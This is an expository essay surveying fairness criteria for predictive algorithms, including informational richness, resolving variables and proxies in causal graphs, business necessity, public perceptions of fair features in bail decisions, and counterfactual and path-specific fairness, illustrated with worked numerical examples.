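One could redefine the signal to leave out group membership. If the insurer's signal is the probability of being safe given only the driving record, the profiling score fails and the record-only score passes. The bank's income score also passes if its signal is based on income. Most people want these results, but they depend on somebody first deciding that the insurer may use the record and not the group. That person would also have to exclude features that reveal the group, or the insurer could still use them for profiling.

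Parity by Signal is a test of whether a predictor uses information accurately. It doesn't settle whether anyone should use that information. Baer and colleagues encounter this limit in their own example of a college that wants to predict which students will drop out. The admissions committee is willing to use test scores but wants to ignore socioeconomic status, which also affects dropping out. The committee can't satisfy Parity by Signal if it makes full use of the scores while ignoring status entirely, because students with the same true risk can then get different predictions depending on their race.

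### Adding information

The signal also depends on which features are available. A bank that has never recorded interest rates could satisfy Parity by Signal with credit ratings alone, since the ratings would be all the information it had. In *Informational Richness and its Impact on Algorithmic Fairness*, Di Bello and Gong examine what happens as a predictor has more information. They use "informational richness" to mean roughly how many relevant features a prediction takes into account. They compare a doctor who makes a diagnosis from a few symptoms with one who considers all of them.

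Di Bello and Gong simulated people with 20 attributes each. A weighted sum of the attributes fully determined whether the outcome occurred. Group membership had no direct effect on the outcome, but the distributions of eight attributes differed between the two groups, so the base rates differed too. They then fitted a series of models, from one with no attributes to one with all 20. They also varied the order in which they added attributes, the number of training cases (100,000 or 100), and whether some attributes were mis-specified.

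With enough data and the right attributes, adding more attributes made predictions more accurate and brought the groups closer in how often positive predictions were right. False positive and false negative rates were equal across groups for the model with no attributes and for the one with all 20, but in between, an extra attribute could widen or narrow the gap.

The gap could even reverse. In models with only the 12 attributes unrelated to group, the group with the higher base rate had fewer false positives and more false negatives than the other group. Members of that group tend to have values on the other eight attributes that make the outcome more likely, so those who avoid it must have especially low-risk values on the 12 attributes the model uses. The model therefore seldom flags them by mistake.

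Di Bello and Gong conclude that equal error rates deserve little weight as a fairness criterion. The simulation shows that an error-rate gap is a poor guide to whether a developer is improving a predictor, but it is weaker evidence that such gaps don't matter. The models had the right mathematical form, and in the main runs every attribute was relevant, so more information was likely to help. Someone who is refused a loan because the bank knows too little about her also has a complaint, whether or not the gap would shrink steadily with more data. Di Bello and Gong would agree, but they would blame the bank's lack of information rather than the unequal error rates.

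Di Bello and Gong also tried a version in which the attributes determined only the probability of the outcome, not the outcome itself. Accuracy and all the fairness measures got worse, and differences between the groups remained even when the predictor used all 20 attributes. They suggest that developers should aim to get close to this remaining disparity instead of trying to eliminate it.

The main warning concerns the bias-variance trade-off. A model with too few features misses real differences between people, but each added feature leaves fewer people who share the same combination, which makes estimates less reliable. Twenty yes-or-no features allow 1,048,576 combinations, about ten times the number of people in the larger training set. A regression model reduces this problem by assuming that the features' effects add up, but doesn't eliminate it. With only 100 training cases, even the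 model with all 20 features made mistakes.

Di Bello and Gong argue that applying the same threshold to two groups is an empty gesture if a lender examines one group's applications carefully and the other's superficially. They propose assessing every group with equal care. In their simulation, the groups needed different numbers of features to reach the same accuracy, so equal care might require using more features for one group than for another.

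### Too little information, or too much

Hinsch (2026), in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, uses a similar idea to explain what is wrong with judging people by their group. He imagines an employer who hesitates to promote women because they leave promising careers for family reasons more often than men do. An ambitious woman who has no such plans tells him, "Don't judge me by my group!" Hinsch objects less to the use of probabilities than to how little information they rest on. An estimate that ignores the woman's age, education and professional record is, in his view, unreliable and to some extent unfair.

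He admits that more information might not fully answer her complaint. Even if the employer considered everything else, her sex could still count against her statistically, and he grants that one may have qualms about this. If those qualms are justified, the employer's lack of information can't fully explain the wrong.

Hinsch's own formal test for discrimination requires predictions to be right equally often in each group. A redlining bank could pass that test while using very little information. He partly addresses this by also requiring the risk of error to be reasonable in absolute terms, but he doesn't say how low it must be.

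Di Bello and Gong also point out that gathering more information takes time and money and can intrude on people's privacy. They don't want developers to collect extra data only about groups for which predictions are poor, since this could increase surveillance of communities that are already marginalized. In Hinsch's example, the fact that would help the woman most is that she doesn't plan to leave work to raise children, but many people would say that an employer shouldn't ask about that.

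### What people consider fair

Infra-marginality is an argument for comparing only people with similar risk or merit, but not everyone accepts that restriction. *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (2025) treats it as one of two stances people can choose between. The other emphasizes systemic inequities between groups, so it allows comparisons between people whose estimated merit differs.

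In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) asked participants about an imaginary system that detects cancer in patients of "Race A" and "Race B". In one question, a model trained only on Race A was 88% accurate, a model trained only on Race B was 78% accurate, and there was three times as much data for Race A as for Race B. Participants rated the fairness of three possible final systems from 1 to 7. The first was 88% accurate for both races, the second was 83% accurate for both, and the third was 88% accurate for Race A and 78% accurate for Race B. The 28 questions combined seven sets of accuracy figures with four sets of data amounts.

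When the separate models were equally accurate, participants preferred systems that treated the races equally. When the models' accuracy differed by 10 percentage points, participants gave the highest average rating to the system that kept the difference. Its lead over the system that gave both races the average accuracy was statistically significant. Its lead over the system that gave both races the higher accuracy was weaker, with p < 0.1 in only three of four comparisons.

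Participants' ratings also depended on how much data there was for each race. When the race with less accurate predictions also had less data, the ratings of the three systems didn't differ significantly. When it had more data, participants more clearly favoured keeping the gap in accuracy, perhaps because a shortage of data could no longer explain it. This fits the idea that people tolerate a gap when they think the cases are harder to predict, and are less sure when better data might close it.

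The sample was small and unusual. Of the 380 people who started the survey, 186 didn't finish, and the researchers excluded others for answering too quickly, inconsistently or too uniformly, which left 85. They had recruited through a university's electrical engineering and computer science department, graduate dormitories and data science groups on LinkedIn, and 52 of the 85 rated their knowledge of machine learning above the midpoint of the scale. The researchers also used accuracy figures instead of base rates because they thought participants might misread base rates.

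One result is hard to reconcile with infra-marginality. A system that is 88% accurate for both races is better for Race B than one that is 88% accurate for Race A and 78% accurate for Race B, and it is no worse for Race A. Lower accuracy can be excusable when cases are harder, but that is no reason to prefer it when higher accuracy is available. Tong and colleagues suggest that participants judged the final systems against the original figures. If so, the ratings partly reflect which numbers participants saw first and are only modest evidence that people think about fairness as infra-marginality recommends.

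## Sorting variables into acceptable and unacceptable

People who object to profiling drivers by group are judging which information an insurer may use. Kilbertus and colleagues express such judgements as labels on a causal graph. A resolving variable is a variable that the sensitive attribute influences in a way people accept as non-discriminatory. A proxy is one that the sensitive attribute influences and that people think should not affect the prediction, such as a name or the language someone speaks at home.

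The graph doesn't supply these labels. Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020), in *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions*, describe an employer whose decisions depend on applicants' education and hobbies, both of which gender influences:

gender → education → hiring decision

gender → hobby → hiring decision

They accept education as a reason for hiring men and women at different rates, but treat hobbies as a proxy for gender. The two variables have the same position in the graph, so treating them differently must rest on a judgement about hiring.

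### The sceptic and the benevolent view

Many variables are not obviously acceptable or unacceptable, and Kilbertus and colleagues describe two ways of treating them. A sceptic objects to every path from the sensitive attribute to the prediction unless it passes through a resolving variable. Someone who takes the benevolent view accepts every path unless it passes through a proxy.

Their definitions use directed paths, which follow the arrows forward. A variable exhibits unresolved discrimination if it is not resolving and a directed path reaches it from the sensitive attribute without passing through a resolving variable. It exhibits potential proxy discrimination if it is not a proxy and a directed path reaches it from the sensitive attribute through a proxy. This discrimination is only "potential" because a predictor can make a proxy's influences along different paths cancel. A predictor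 R exhibits no proxy discrimination overall if the distribution of its predictions, P(R | do(P = p)), is the same for every value p to which the proxy P is set.

If nobody has labelled hobbies, the sceptic objects to their use, so in effect the employer must justify each feature. The benevolent view allows their use, so the critic must justify each objection. One reason for the benevolent view, from Kilbertus and colleagues, is that race or gender may influence so much of a person's life that allowing only a few approved features is too restrictive.

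Read literally, the benevolent view would allow a direct arrow from group membership to the score, as in the insurer's profiling. But a predictor never has access to race or gender itself, only to some record or sign of it, which anyone can label a proxy. Distinguishing an attribute from its proxy also helps in experiments, where a researcher can change the name on an application but not the applicant's race.

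Two ways of labelling variables give causal versions of familiar criteria. If no variables count as resolving, the sensitive attribute may not influence the prediction at all, which resembles independence. Treating only the outcome as resolving gives a criterion that resembles separation. The causal versions ignore correlations that the attribute doesn't cause. Baer and colleagues imagine that personality influences both people's religion and how many traffic tickets they get. Insurance premiums based on tickets would then differ between religions, which violates independence. But religion doesn't affect the premiums, so they are acceptable even if no variables count as resolving.

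### Two departments

Kilbertus and colleagues took their motivating case from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's discussion of the Berkeley admissions, where the gap between men and women disappeared within departments. For Pearl, the relevant question is whether gender affected decisions other than through the choice of department, which makes department choice a resolving variable. Bhadane and colleagues' doubts about unrecorded influences still apply to the real data, so an invented university is a cleaner test.

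Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply, and each department treats its own applicants alike.

| | Department admitting 60% | Department admitting 20% | Both departments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 480 of 800 | 40 of 200 | 520 of 1,000 (52%) |
| Group 2 | 120 of 200 | 160 of 800 | 280 of 1,000 (28%) |

With the same admission records, the judgement depends on how department choice is labelled. Both the sceptic and the benevolent view accept these results if it is a resolving variable, and both object if it is a proxy. If it has no label, only the sceptic objects.

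There are reasons for each label. Applicants choose where to apply, and a department can't admit people who didn't apply to it. But teachers may have steered group 2 away from the less selective department, and the university itself decided how many places each department has.

Rejecting department choice as a justification also leaves open what the university should do. It has 800 places, so equal rates mean admitting 400 people from each group. If the departments keep their current numbers of places, the first must admit all 200 of its applicants from group 2 and half of its 800 from group 1, and the second must give all 200 of its places to group 2. If the university instead moves 200 places from the first department to the second, each can admit 40% of its applicants. Both groups then have an overall rate of 40%, and neither department has to treat applicants differently because of their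 group. Someone who objects to the original figures may therefore have a complaint about how the university divides its places, not about how departments choose among applicants.

### Why the records can't settle it

Kilbertus and colleagues prove in their first theorem that, even when the resolving variables have been specified, no observational criterion can determine in general whether the most accurate predictor exhibits unresolved discrimination. The same holds for the most accurate predictor that satisfies separation.

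The proof uses the insurer and the bank, whose tables of data have the same joint distribution. Suppose we label the bank's income column, and the matching column in the insurer's table, as resolving. In the bank's graph, group membership can reach the score only through income, so there is no unresolved discrimination. In the insurer's graph, an arrow runs directly from group membership to the score, so there is unresolved discrimination. An observational criterion gives the same result for both, so it will be wrong about one of them.

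If the outcome is the resolving variable, the two cases differ for predictors that satisfy separation. Group membership then affects the insurer's score only through safe driving, but affects the bank's score directly.

A column's label also has to fit what the column contains. If the insurer added group membership to the driving record in advance and somebody labelled the resulting column acceptable, the profiling would pass the sceptic's test.

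### Removing a proxy's influence

If the causal graph is known and its effects are linear, a developer can remove a proxy's influence without giving up the features it affects. Suppose the sensitive attribute A influences a proxy P and a feature X, and the proxy also influences the feature:

P = αP·A + NP

X = αX·A + β·P + NX

R = λP·P + λX·X

Here αP and αX are the effects of A on the proxy and the feature, β is the effect of the proxy on the feature, and NP and NX stand for everything else that influences them. The developer chooses the weights λP and λX. If somebody sets the proxy to a value p, the prediction becomes:

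R = (λP + λX·β)·p + λX·(αX·A + NX)

The proxy has no overall influence when the first bracket is zero, that is, when λP = −λX·β. With β = 0.5 and λX = 2, the proxy's weight must be −1. Raising the proxy by 1 then raises the feature by 0.5, which adds 1 to the score, and the proxy's own weight subtracts 1.

Deleting the proxy from the inputs would not remove the added 1. Deletion is enough only when the proxy has no directed path to another feature. The method therefore improves on fairness through unawareness, because it uses the proxy to cancel the proxy's effect.

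The developer must know the causal effect β, which ordinary regression may estimate incorrectly. Suppose A raises both the proxy and the feature by 1 per unit, and A and NP each have a variance of 1. A regression of the feature on the proxy then gives a slope of 1 instead of the true effect of 0.5, because A creates part of the correlation. A developer who used that slope would set the proxy's weight to −2, and each extra unit of the proxy would lower the score by 1, a disadvantage as large as the unfair advantage the correction was meant to remove.

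The corrected score still contains the term λX·αX·A, the influence that reaches the feature without passing through the proxy. This influence is acceptable on the benevolent view but not on the sceptical one.

Suppose a resolving variable E takes the proxy's place in the graph. The sceptic accepts influence through E and wants to remove the rest, λX·αX·A. No weight on E can cancel that term. A predictor without access to A can avoid it reliably only by setting λX to zero, which discards the feature X and the acceptable influence that reaches X through E. If the predictor can use A, the developer can cancel the term by giving A the weight λA = −λX·αX, which is −6 when αX = 3 and λX = 2.

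The sceptic's stricter standard can therefore require the predictor to use group membership. A lender that can't legally consider race would have to drop the feature instead. Kilbertus and colleagues didn't test these procedures on real data. Both procedures depend on a correct graph and on the form of the equations.

### Test scores and family background

In Baer and colleagues' college example, the admissions committee wants to use SAT scores, but not socioeconomic status, to predict who will drop out. Race influences both, so for this committee the SAT score is a resolving variable and socioeconomic status is not.

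Independence is too strict for this committee, since it would let the prediction use only the part of the SAT score that is unrelated to race. Baer and colleagues instead require that race have no effect on the prediction except through the score. Formally, P(R | do(A = a), do(SAT = x)) must be the same for every race a at each score x. In their graph this simplifies to R ⊥ A | SAT, meaning that among applicants with the same SAT score, predictions have the same distribution in every racial group.

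This looks much like fairness through unawareness, which conditions on every feature, so any fixed rule satisfies it. The committee's version excludes some rules only because it does not condition on status, so which rules it excludes depends entirely on the choice of variables to condition on.

Suppose half the applicants with an SAT score of 1200 belong to group a and half to group b. In group a, 70% come from well-off families, compared with 30% in group b. Well-off students drop out 10% of the time and others 30%. A predictor that uses socioeconomic status gives more people in group b the higher risk, which violates the criterion. One that uses only the SAT score gives everybody a risk of 20%, which satisfies it. But the true dropout rates are 16% in group a and 24% in group b, so sufficiency fails. The committee accepts less accurate predictions so that it doesn't count poverty against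 applicants.

Even people who agree on the labels can disagree about a path with both kinds of variable on it. If well-off families pay for tutoring that raises test scores, race influences the prediction along this path:

race → socioeconomic status → SAT score → prediction

The sceptic accepts the path because the SAT score is a resolving variable. Under the benevolent view, however, anyone who labels status a proxy must object to the path. Settling such cases requires judging whole paths one by one, as in work on path-specific fairness, an approach Kilbertus and colleagues considered more comprehensive but tedious.

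Baer and colleagues add that if another variable confounds the SAT score, the condition R ⊥ A | SAT may no longer be equivalent to the causal requirement. The committee might then be unable to check the requirement from its records.

### Business necessity

American employment law contains a version of this sorting. An employer whose practices disadvantage a protected group can defend them by showing that they are job-related and serve a business necessity. In *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2023) built a test of predictors around this idea.

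They divide the link between group and prediction into three routes. The direct route runs straight from the attribute to the prediction, and the indirect route passes through things the attribute influences. The spurious route runs through variables such as age that may vary with race without race causing them. For each route, somebody decides whether business necessity covers it. A route that isn't covered must contribute nothing to the gap between the groups' predictions, while a covered route must contribute exactly as much to that gap as it does to the gap in actual outcomes. This second condition is a useful addition to the labels of Kilbertus and colleagues, which permit influence through a resolving variable without limiting how large that influence may be.

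Plečko and Bareinboim argue that independence and sufficiency are opposite ends of one range. If business necessity covers no route, every route's contribution must be zero, and independence follows. If it covers all routes, the predictor may reflect every difference in the outcomes, which they associate with sufficiency. Covering only some routes gives criteria in between.

The second end of the range is looser than they suggest. If all three contributions match, the groups' average predictions differ by exactly as much as their base rates. Benjamin Eva calls this condition base rate tracking, and a predictor can satisfy it without satisfying sufficiency. For example, a bank could score everyone at their group's base rate plus a random number. The gap between the average scores would match the gap between the base rates, but people from different groups with the same score would have different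 chances of repaying. The true probability of the outcome given all the features satisfies both conditions.

To show how the test works, Plečko and Bareinboim imagine that a court in Broward County accepts the use of age and sex to predict reoffending but rejects the direct and indirect routes from race. The indirect route runs through juvenile offences, prior offences and the degree of the current charge. The table gives each route's contribution, in percentage points, to the gap between non-white and white defendants.

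| Route | Gap in actual reoffending | Gap in COMPAS predictions | What the imagined court requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | −0.1 | 6.0 | zero |
| Through criminal record and charge | 5.1 | 7.7 | zero |
| Through age and sex | 3.2 | 3.8 | equal to the gap in reoffending |

COMPAS fails on the first two routes and passes on the third, where the difference is not statistically significant. Plečko and Bareinboim also built a predictor that passes on all three. They varied which routes the court accepts. The results were closest to independence when the court accepted none, and they were closest to sufficiency and most accurate when it accepted both criminal record and demographics.

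Race is not an input to COMPAS, so its effect on the score is "direct" only in the sense that it doesn't pass through a recorded variable. If the 6-point estimate is right, race must reach the score through something the analysis left out, such as other answers on the questionnaire. Adding those answers to the data would move some or all of the 6 points to the indirect effect, where a court might accept them.

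The same problem affects a recent audit of AI systems that screen résumés. Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, generated 60,884 résumés from American population statistics and had eight models score how well applicants suited a job. They counted education and work experience as business necessity, and names and addresses as proxies. In 53 of 120 combinations of model, occupation, résumé format and protected attribute, both kinds of variable carried a significant effect. Only qualifications did so in 6, and only proxies in another 6. In 6 cases, direct and indirect effects roughly cancelled each other out, so comparing average scores would not have revealed them.

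Yu and colleagues also found a direct effect in 49 of the 80 cases where the résumé didn't state or show the attribute. They infer that the models detected applicants' gender or race from other details. But if a model is given only a résumé, its output can depend only on what the résumé contains. Some of this effect may well come from names, since the study grouped variables with many values into broader categories, and two first names in one category can still suggest different genders. If so, that part of the effect should be counted as a proxy effect.

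Accepting a route also doesn't settle how large a gap in decisions it can justify. In *Mind the Gap* (2024), Plečko and Bareinboim describe a company that used to hire 49% of female applicants and 51% of male ones. A predictor trained on these records gives every woman a score of 0.49 and every man a score of 0.51. If the company hires everyone who scores at least 0.5, it hires all the men and none of the women, and a gap of 2 percentage points becomes a gap of 100. They distinguish weak business necessity, which covers only the gap that already exists in outcomes, from strong business necessity, which also covers what the threshold adds.

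### Who decides what is acceptable

The technical methods take the sorting as given. In *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (2026), an analyst has a language model write stories about job applicants, removing sex's direct effect on employment and salary but keeping its effect through education. The analyst chooses which effects business necessity covers. Plečko and Bareinboim call the choice in their COMPAS example arbitrary and write that social consensus and legal requirements usually determine it. Yu and colleagues warn that their sorting may not apply in other countries or industries.

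Sometimes the purpose of a decision shows whether a variable is acceptable. *Equality, Equity, and Causality in Fairness Research* discusses educational tests, where the ability a test measures acts as a resolving variable. If one group answers a question correctly more often because its members know more mathematics, the test is working as intended. If some people do worse than others of equal ability because of their group, the question is unfair. This works because people largely agree about what a mathematics test is for. They agree much less about what university admissions are for, so the purpose of admissions won't settle whether department choice is acceptable.

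*Causal Humility* points out that one analyst may treat education or occupation as a legitimate explanation while another treats it as a sign of accumulated disadvantage. It separates this disagreement about values from uncertainty about which variables influence which, because better data can reduce some of the uncertainty but can't determine which influences are acceptable.

### What people accept in predicting crime

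In *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues (2018) examined which kind of disagreement matters more. They told American respondents that judges in Broward County use a program to help decide whom to release on bail, and asked whether it was fair to use each of ten kinds of information from the COMPAS questionnaire. The main survey had 196 experienced workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and 380 people from a panel that roughly matched the population. The table gives the Mechanical Turk results, and the remaining respondents chose the neutral midpoint.

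| Information about the defendant | Fair to use | Unfair to use |
|---|---|---|
| Current charges | 95% | 3% |
| Own criminal history | 94% | 3% |
| Substance abuse | 68% | 24% |
| Stability of employment and housing | 62% | 29% |
| Personality | 46% | 44% |
| Attitudes to crime | 40% | 51% |
| Neighbourhood safety | 30% | 64% |
| Criminal history of family and friends | 26% | 67% |
| Social life and free time | 23% | 70% |
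| Education and behaviour at school | 21% | 71% |

Most respondents considered half of these features unfair, but they agreed strongly about only two. The broader panel ranked the features similarly but agreed less.

Respondents also rated each feature on eight properties:

- whether anyone can assess it reliably
- whether it is relevant to the decision
- whether it is private
- whether people can change it by choice
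- whether it can cause someone to breach bail
- whether using it can create a vicious cycle
- whether using it can harm legally protected groups
- whether membership of such a group can cause it

Relevance mattered most, with each extra point on the seven-point relevance scale multiplying the odds of a "fair" rating by 2.47. The multipliers were 1.29 for causing a breach of bail, 1.27 for reliability and 1.18 for choice. Privacy and vicious cycles made a "fair" rating slightly less likely.

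The two properties about protected groups had no statistically significant effect once the researchers accounted for the other properties. This fits poorly with the approach of Kilbertus and colleagues, in which both the sceptic and the benevolent view start from what the sensitive attribute influences. Respondents seem to have first considered whether the information was relevant to bail.

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues then trained one model to predict fairness ratings from the eight properties. It was correct about 88% of the time for the Mechanical Turk sample and 87% for the panel. Always guessing "fair" would have been correct about 57% of the time for the Mechanical Turk sample, if neutral answers count as fair. Since a single model worked for most respondents, the researchers concluded that people weigh the properties in similar ways and disagree mainly about which features have them.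 Agreement was especially low on the causal properties, and lowest on the two about protected groups. The researchers hope that better data could settle these factual disputes, and that people who reason in the same way could then agree about fairness.

That conclusion is too optimistic. The most influential property, relevance, is partly a moral one. Someone who believes that a defendant's friends shouldn't count against him may call their arrests irrelevant to the decision, and no data set would change that belief. The same people also rated each feature's properties and its fairness, so they may have adjusted one answer to fit the other. The researchers ran a separate survey without the fairness questions and found similar property ratings overall. This makes a large shift in the average ratings unlikely, but it doesn't show that individuals judged the two independently.

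### Whether public opinion can justify a sorting

There are good reasons to consult the public. Courts act in its name, and engineers have no special authority to decide whether a defendant's schooling should affect bail. Surveys can also reveal objections that researchers miss. None of the features that most respondents rejected records a person's race or sex, so a developer who checked only for discrimination might have kept them all.

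But a survey shows what people accept, which may differ from what is acceptable. A majority can approve of a feature because they benefit from its use. Only 9% of the Mechanical Turk sample and 12% of the panel were African American, whereas ProPublica's data for Broward County contained more black defendants than white. A sample that matches the national population can show what Americans think, but it gives little weight to the people the tool is most often used on. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues say that the reasoning they found isn't "objectively true" and probably depends on culture.

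Even near-unanimous opinion can rest on a mistake about the facts. Respondents overwhelmingly accepted the use of a defendant's criminal history, which Plečko and Bareinboim's imagined court rejected. A criminal record reflects both what someone did and how closely the police watched them. Respondents who think only about the person's conduct may approve of a feature that they would question after learning about the effect of policing.

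Public opinion is therefore more useful for challenging a proposed sorting than for justifying it. If most people reject a feature, anyone who wants to use it should have to justify doing so. People's reasons can be more helpful than the totals, because others can check whether those reasons are applied consistently. Someone who rejects neighbourhood safety because defendants often can't choose where they live should also reject the criminal history of a defendant's parents. They should also reconsider unstable employment, which 62% of the Mechanical Turk respondents considered fair to use.

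## Asking what would have happened to a member of another group

People who reject a feature often have a particular person in mind, such as a defendant who would have lived in a safer neighbourhood and had a lower risk score if he had been white. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, turned this thought into a criterion. Counterfactual fairness requires that a person's prediction would be the same had they belonged to another group. For someone from group a with features x, it requires the following for every other group a′ and every prediction r:

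P(R_a = r | X = x, A = a) = P(R_a′ = r | X = x, A = a)

R_a is the prediction this person gets as a member of group a, and R_a′ is the one they would have got as a member of group a′. Both sides condition on the person's actual features and actual group, so the comparison is between two versions of the same person.

The criterion is easy to confuse with a much weaker one. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) describes a loan decision that stays the same when the applicant's race changes, "provided all other attributes remain constant", which is just fairness through unawareness. Kusner and colleagues' definition holds constant only the things that race doesn't influence, so the applicant's other features change along with her race.

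### Computing a counterfactual prediction

The calculation needs a causal graph and an equation for each variable in it. The equations include unobserved traits, written U, which stand for everything about a person that the recorded variables don't explain. There are three steps:

1. Infer the person's unobserved traits from their features and group.
2. Change A to the other group, and leave the traits as they are.
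3. Recompute the features that A influences, and then the prediction.

Kusner and colleagues illustrate this with a car insurer. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also tend to like red cars. Members of one race like red cars more than other people do, but they are no more aggressive and have no more accidents:

race → liking for red cars ← aggressiveness → accidents

Suppose a driver's liking for red cars is X = 2A + U and her accident risk is Y = 3U. A is 1 for the race that prefers red cars and 0 for everyone else, and U and Y are measured relative to the average. A driver with A = 1 and X = 3 must have U = 1. If her race were different, A would be 0, U would still be 1, and X would fall to 1.

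If the two groups are the same size and U has a variance of 1, the best linear prediction from X alone is 1.5(X − 1). This gives her a risk of 3 in the real world and 0 in the counterfactual one, so the insurer would charge her more because of her race. The best prediction from both X and A is 3(X − 2A), which gives her a risk of 3 in both worlds. Here the insurer has to use race to be counterfactually fair, and doing so also makes its predictions more accurate.

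The fair formula still gives different predictions to people with the same features. A driver with A = 0 who likes red cars just as much (X = 3) gets a prediction of 9. Her liking for red cars is unusual in her group, so it's stronger evidence of aggressiveness.

An accurate predictor can violate counterfactual fairness when group membership influences the outcome. Kusner and colleagues imagine that prejudiced employers turn away qualified people from one group, who then default on loans more often because they have no job. Even a perfect predictor of default, with R = Y, would violate counterfactual fairness, although it would satisfy separation. Kusner and colleagues accept this result and want a bank to predict from traits that group membership doesn't influence, so that it doesn't pass on the employers' prejudice.

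They tried this on records of 21,790 American law students, predicting first-year grades from earlier grades and an entrance exam. They believed that race and sex influenced both features, so a fair predictor couldn't use either one directly. One fair predictor used an unobserved trait, "knowledge", which they assumed to be independent of race and sex. The other used the part of each student's earlier grades and exam score that race and sex didn't predict.

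| Predictor | Typical error |
|---|---|
| All features, including race and sex | 0.873 |
| Without race and sex | 0.894 |
| Estimated knowledge | 0.929 |
| Results relative to race and sex | 0.918 |

The fair predictors had errors about 5% to 6% larger than the most accurate one. These errors were measured against recorded grades, which Kusner and colleagues consider biased, so some of the increase may come from no longer reproducing the bias. In *What Is Fairness?*, Bothmann, Peters and Bischl (2022) instead propose training and evaluating predictors in an approximation of a "fictitious, normatively desired" world, where protected attributes have no effects.

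Nobody can observe what would have happened to a person in another group, and the equations used to work it out are nearly as hard to check. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that even experiments on every variable would generally leave many sets of equations consistent with the results. When they tested the ordinary predictors for counterfactual fairness, they generated the counterfactual students from their own knowledge model, so the results hold only if that model is right.

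### Barring some paths and allowing others

Counterfactual fairness removes every influence of the sensitive attribute, which is too strict for anyone who accepts some of those influences, for example through a resolving variable. Path-specific fairness removes only the influence that travels along chosen paths. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, illustrate it with a college that sees only applicants' race and test scores. Race can influence admission along three paths:

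race → educational opportunities → academic preparation → test score → admission

race → educational opportunities → test score → admission

race → admission

An admissions committee might accept the path through academic preparation, because well-prepared students are more likely to graduate. It might reject the direct path from opportunities to the test score, because that path could reflect access to test preparation or cultural bias in the test. The arrow from race to admission means that the college can consider race directly, for instance for affirmative action.

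To compute a path-specific counterfactual, an analyst changes race but lets the change spread only along the barred path. In the equations that Nilforoshan and colleagues use for a simulation, members of a disadvantaged target group have educational opportunities one point lower on average. An applicant's test score is:

50 + 4 × opportunities + 4 × preparation + opportunities × preparation + chance

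An applicant from the target group whose opportunities, preparation and chance terms are all 0 scores 50. If her race had been different and the change had spread along every path, her opportunities and preparation would both be 1, and she would score 59. If the change had spread only along the barred path, her opportunities would count as 1 in the test score but her preparation would stay at 0, and she would score 54. Path-specific fairness requires the admission rate among applicants of the same race with the same real score to stay the same when counterfactual scores like the 54 replace their real ones.

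The adjustment equals 4 points plus the applicant's preparation, so someone with a preparation of 2 would gain 6 points. Because the committee can't see preparation, it doesn't know how much any particular applicant would gain.

### Correlation without influence

A sensitive attribute can be correlated with a prediction without influencing it, as in the example from Baer and colleagues of car insurance premiums based on traffic tickets:

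religion ← personality → traffic tickets → premium

Suppose half of all drivers are cautious and half are reckless, and that 10% of cautious drivers and 50% of reckless ones have a ticket. Religion a includes 60% of the cautious drivers and 40% of the reckless ones, and the rest belong to religion b. Then 26% of religion a and 34% of religion b have a ticket and pay the higher premium. Independence fails, but nobody pays more because of their religion. If everyone joined the same religion, 30% would have a ticket, whether they joined a or b.

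Baer and colleagues therefore require only that religion have no total effect on the premium:

P(R | do(A = a)) = P(R | do(A = a′))

The reverse can also happen, with equal rates even when there is a large effect. Makhlouf and colleagues describe a school system that fires 5.8% of teachers whose students start the year with low scores, and the same percentage of those whose students start with high scores. But most of the low-scoring classes are in poor neighbourhoods, where the system rarely fires anyone. In rich neighbourhoods it fires 25% of teachers with low-scoring classes and under 7% of the others. The system would fire 13% of all teachers if every class were low-scoring, and about 4% if every class were high-scoring.

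Baer and colleagues call their condition a special case of counterfactual fairness. It is weaker because it concerns only the overall distribution of predictions. Kusner and colleagues reject such conditions because a system could satisfy them by favouring half of a group and harming the other half. Their own definition rules this out only where the recorded features distinguish the two halves. The imaginary university department that tossed a coin to decide whether to admit the men or the women would satisfy their definition, since each applicant has a 50% chance in either world. Kusner and colleagues mention a stricter version, which the department would fail because the prediction itself must be the same in both worlds, but they find it less elegant.

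Counterfactual fairness also allows predictions based on the causes of group membership. This seems harmless when the cause is personality, but it would also allow an insurance premium based on the race of a driver's mother, because changing the driver's race wouldn't change the mother's. Kusner and colleagues reply that the mother's race should then count as a sensitive attribute too. Silva, who helped write the original definition, adds in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) that no formula can decide which attributes are sensitive.

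### What it means to change someone's race

All these calculations assume that it makes sense to change a person's race or sex and work out what follows. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that causal graphs misdescribe these categories. In a causal graph, sex is one variable and its social consequences are others, connected by arrows. In their view, social relations and meanings are part of what sex is. If being a woman in some society partly consists in being expected to look after children, an analyst can't treat that expectation as a separate effect of sex.

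Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021) argue in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* that the analyst has to specify exactly what changes and which imaginary world is similar enough to the real one to be the right comparison. One of their examples is the claim that a bank would have given Nora a loan if she had not been Latina. It's unclear whether the imagined Nora has the same parents, first language and neighbourhood, and different choices can lead to contradictory answers. They conclude that social categories often can't be changed in the way counterfactuals require.

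A common reply is to change only how a decision-maker perceives someone's race, for instance through the name on a job application. Nilforoshan and colleagues also mention hiding people's appearance. These changes are concrete and don't require a theory of race.

The reply works well for a system that reads résumés, but it addresses a narrower question than the original one. Changing the name on a loan application doesn't change a credit rating built over twenty years. In the college example, changing how the committee perceives an applicant's race tests only the direct effect of race on admission, not the effect of race on her schooling. Counterfactual fairness differs from simply ignoring race because it also covers indirect influences of this kind.

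Kusner and colleagues give a broader answer by treating "changing race" as shorthand for many specific changes, such as changes in how teachers perceive a pupil or how landlords treat her family. Each change may be possible even if nobody could make them all at once. Silva likewise rejects the argument that having many components prevents race from being a cause.

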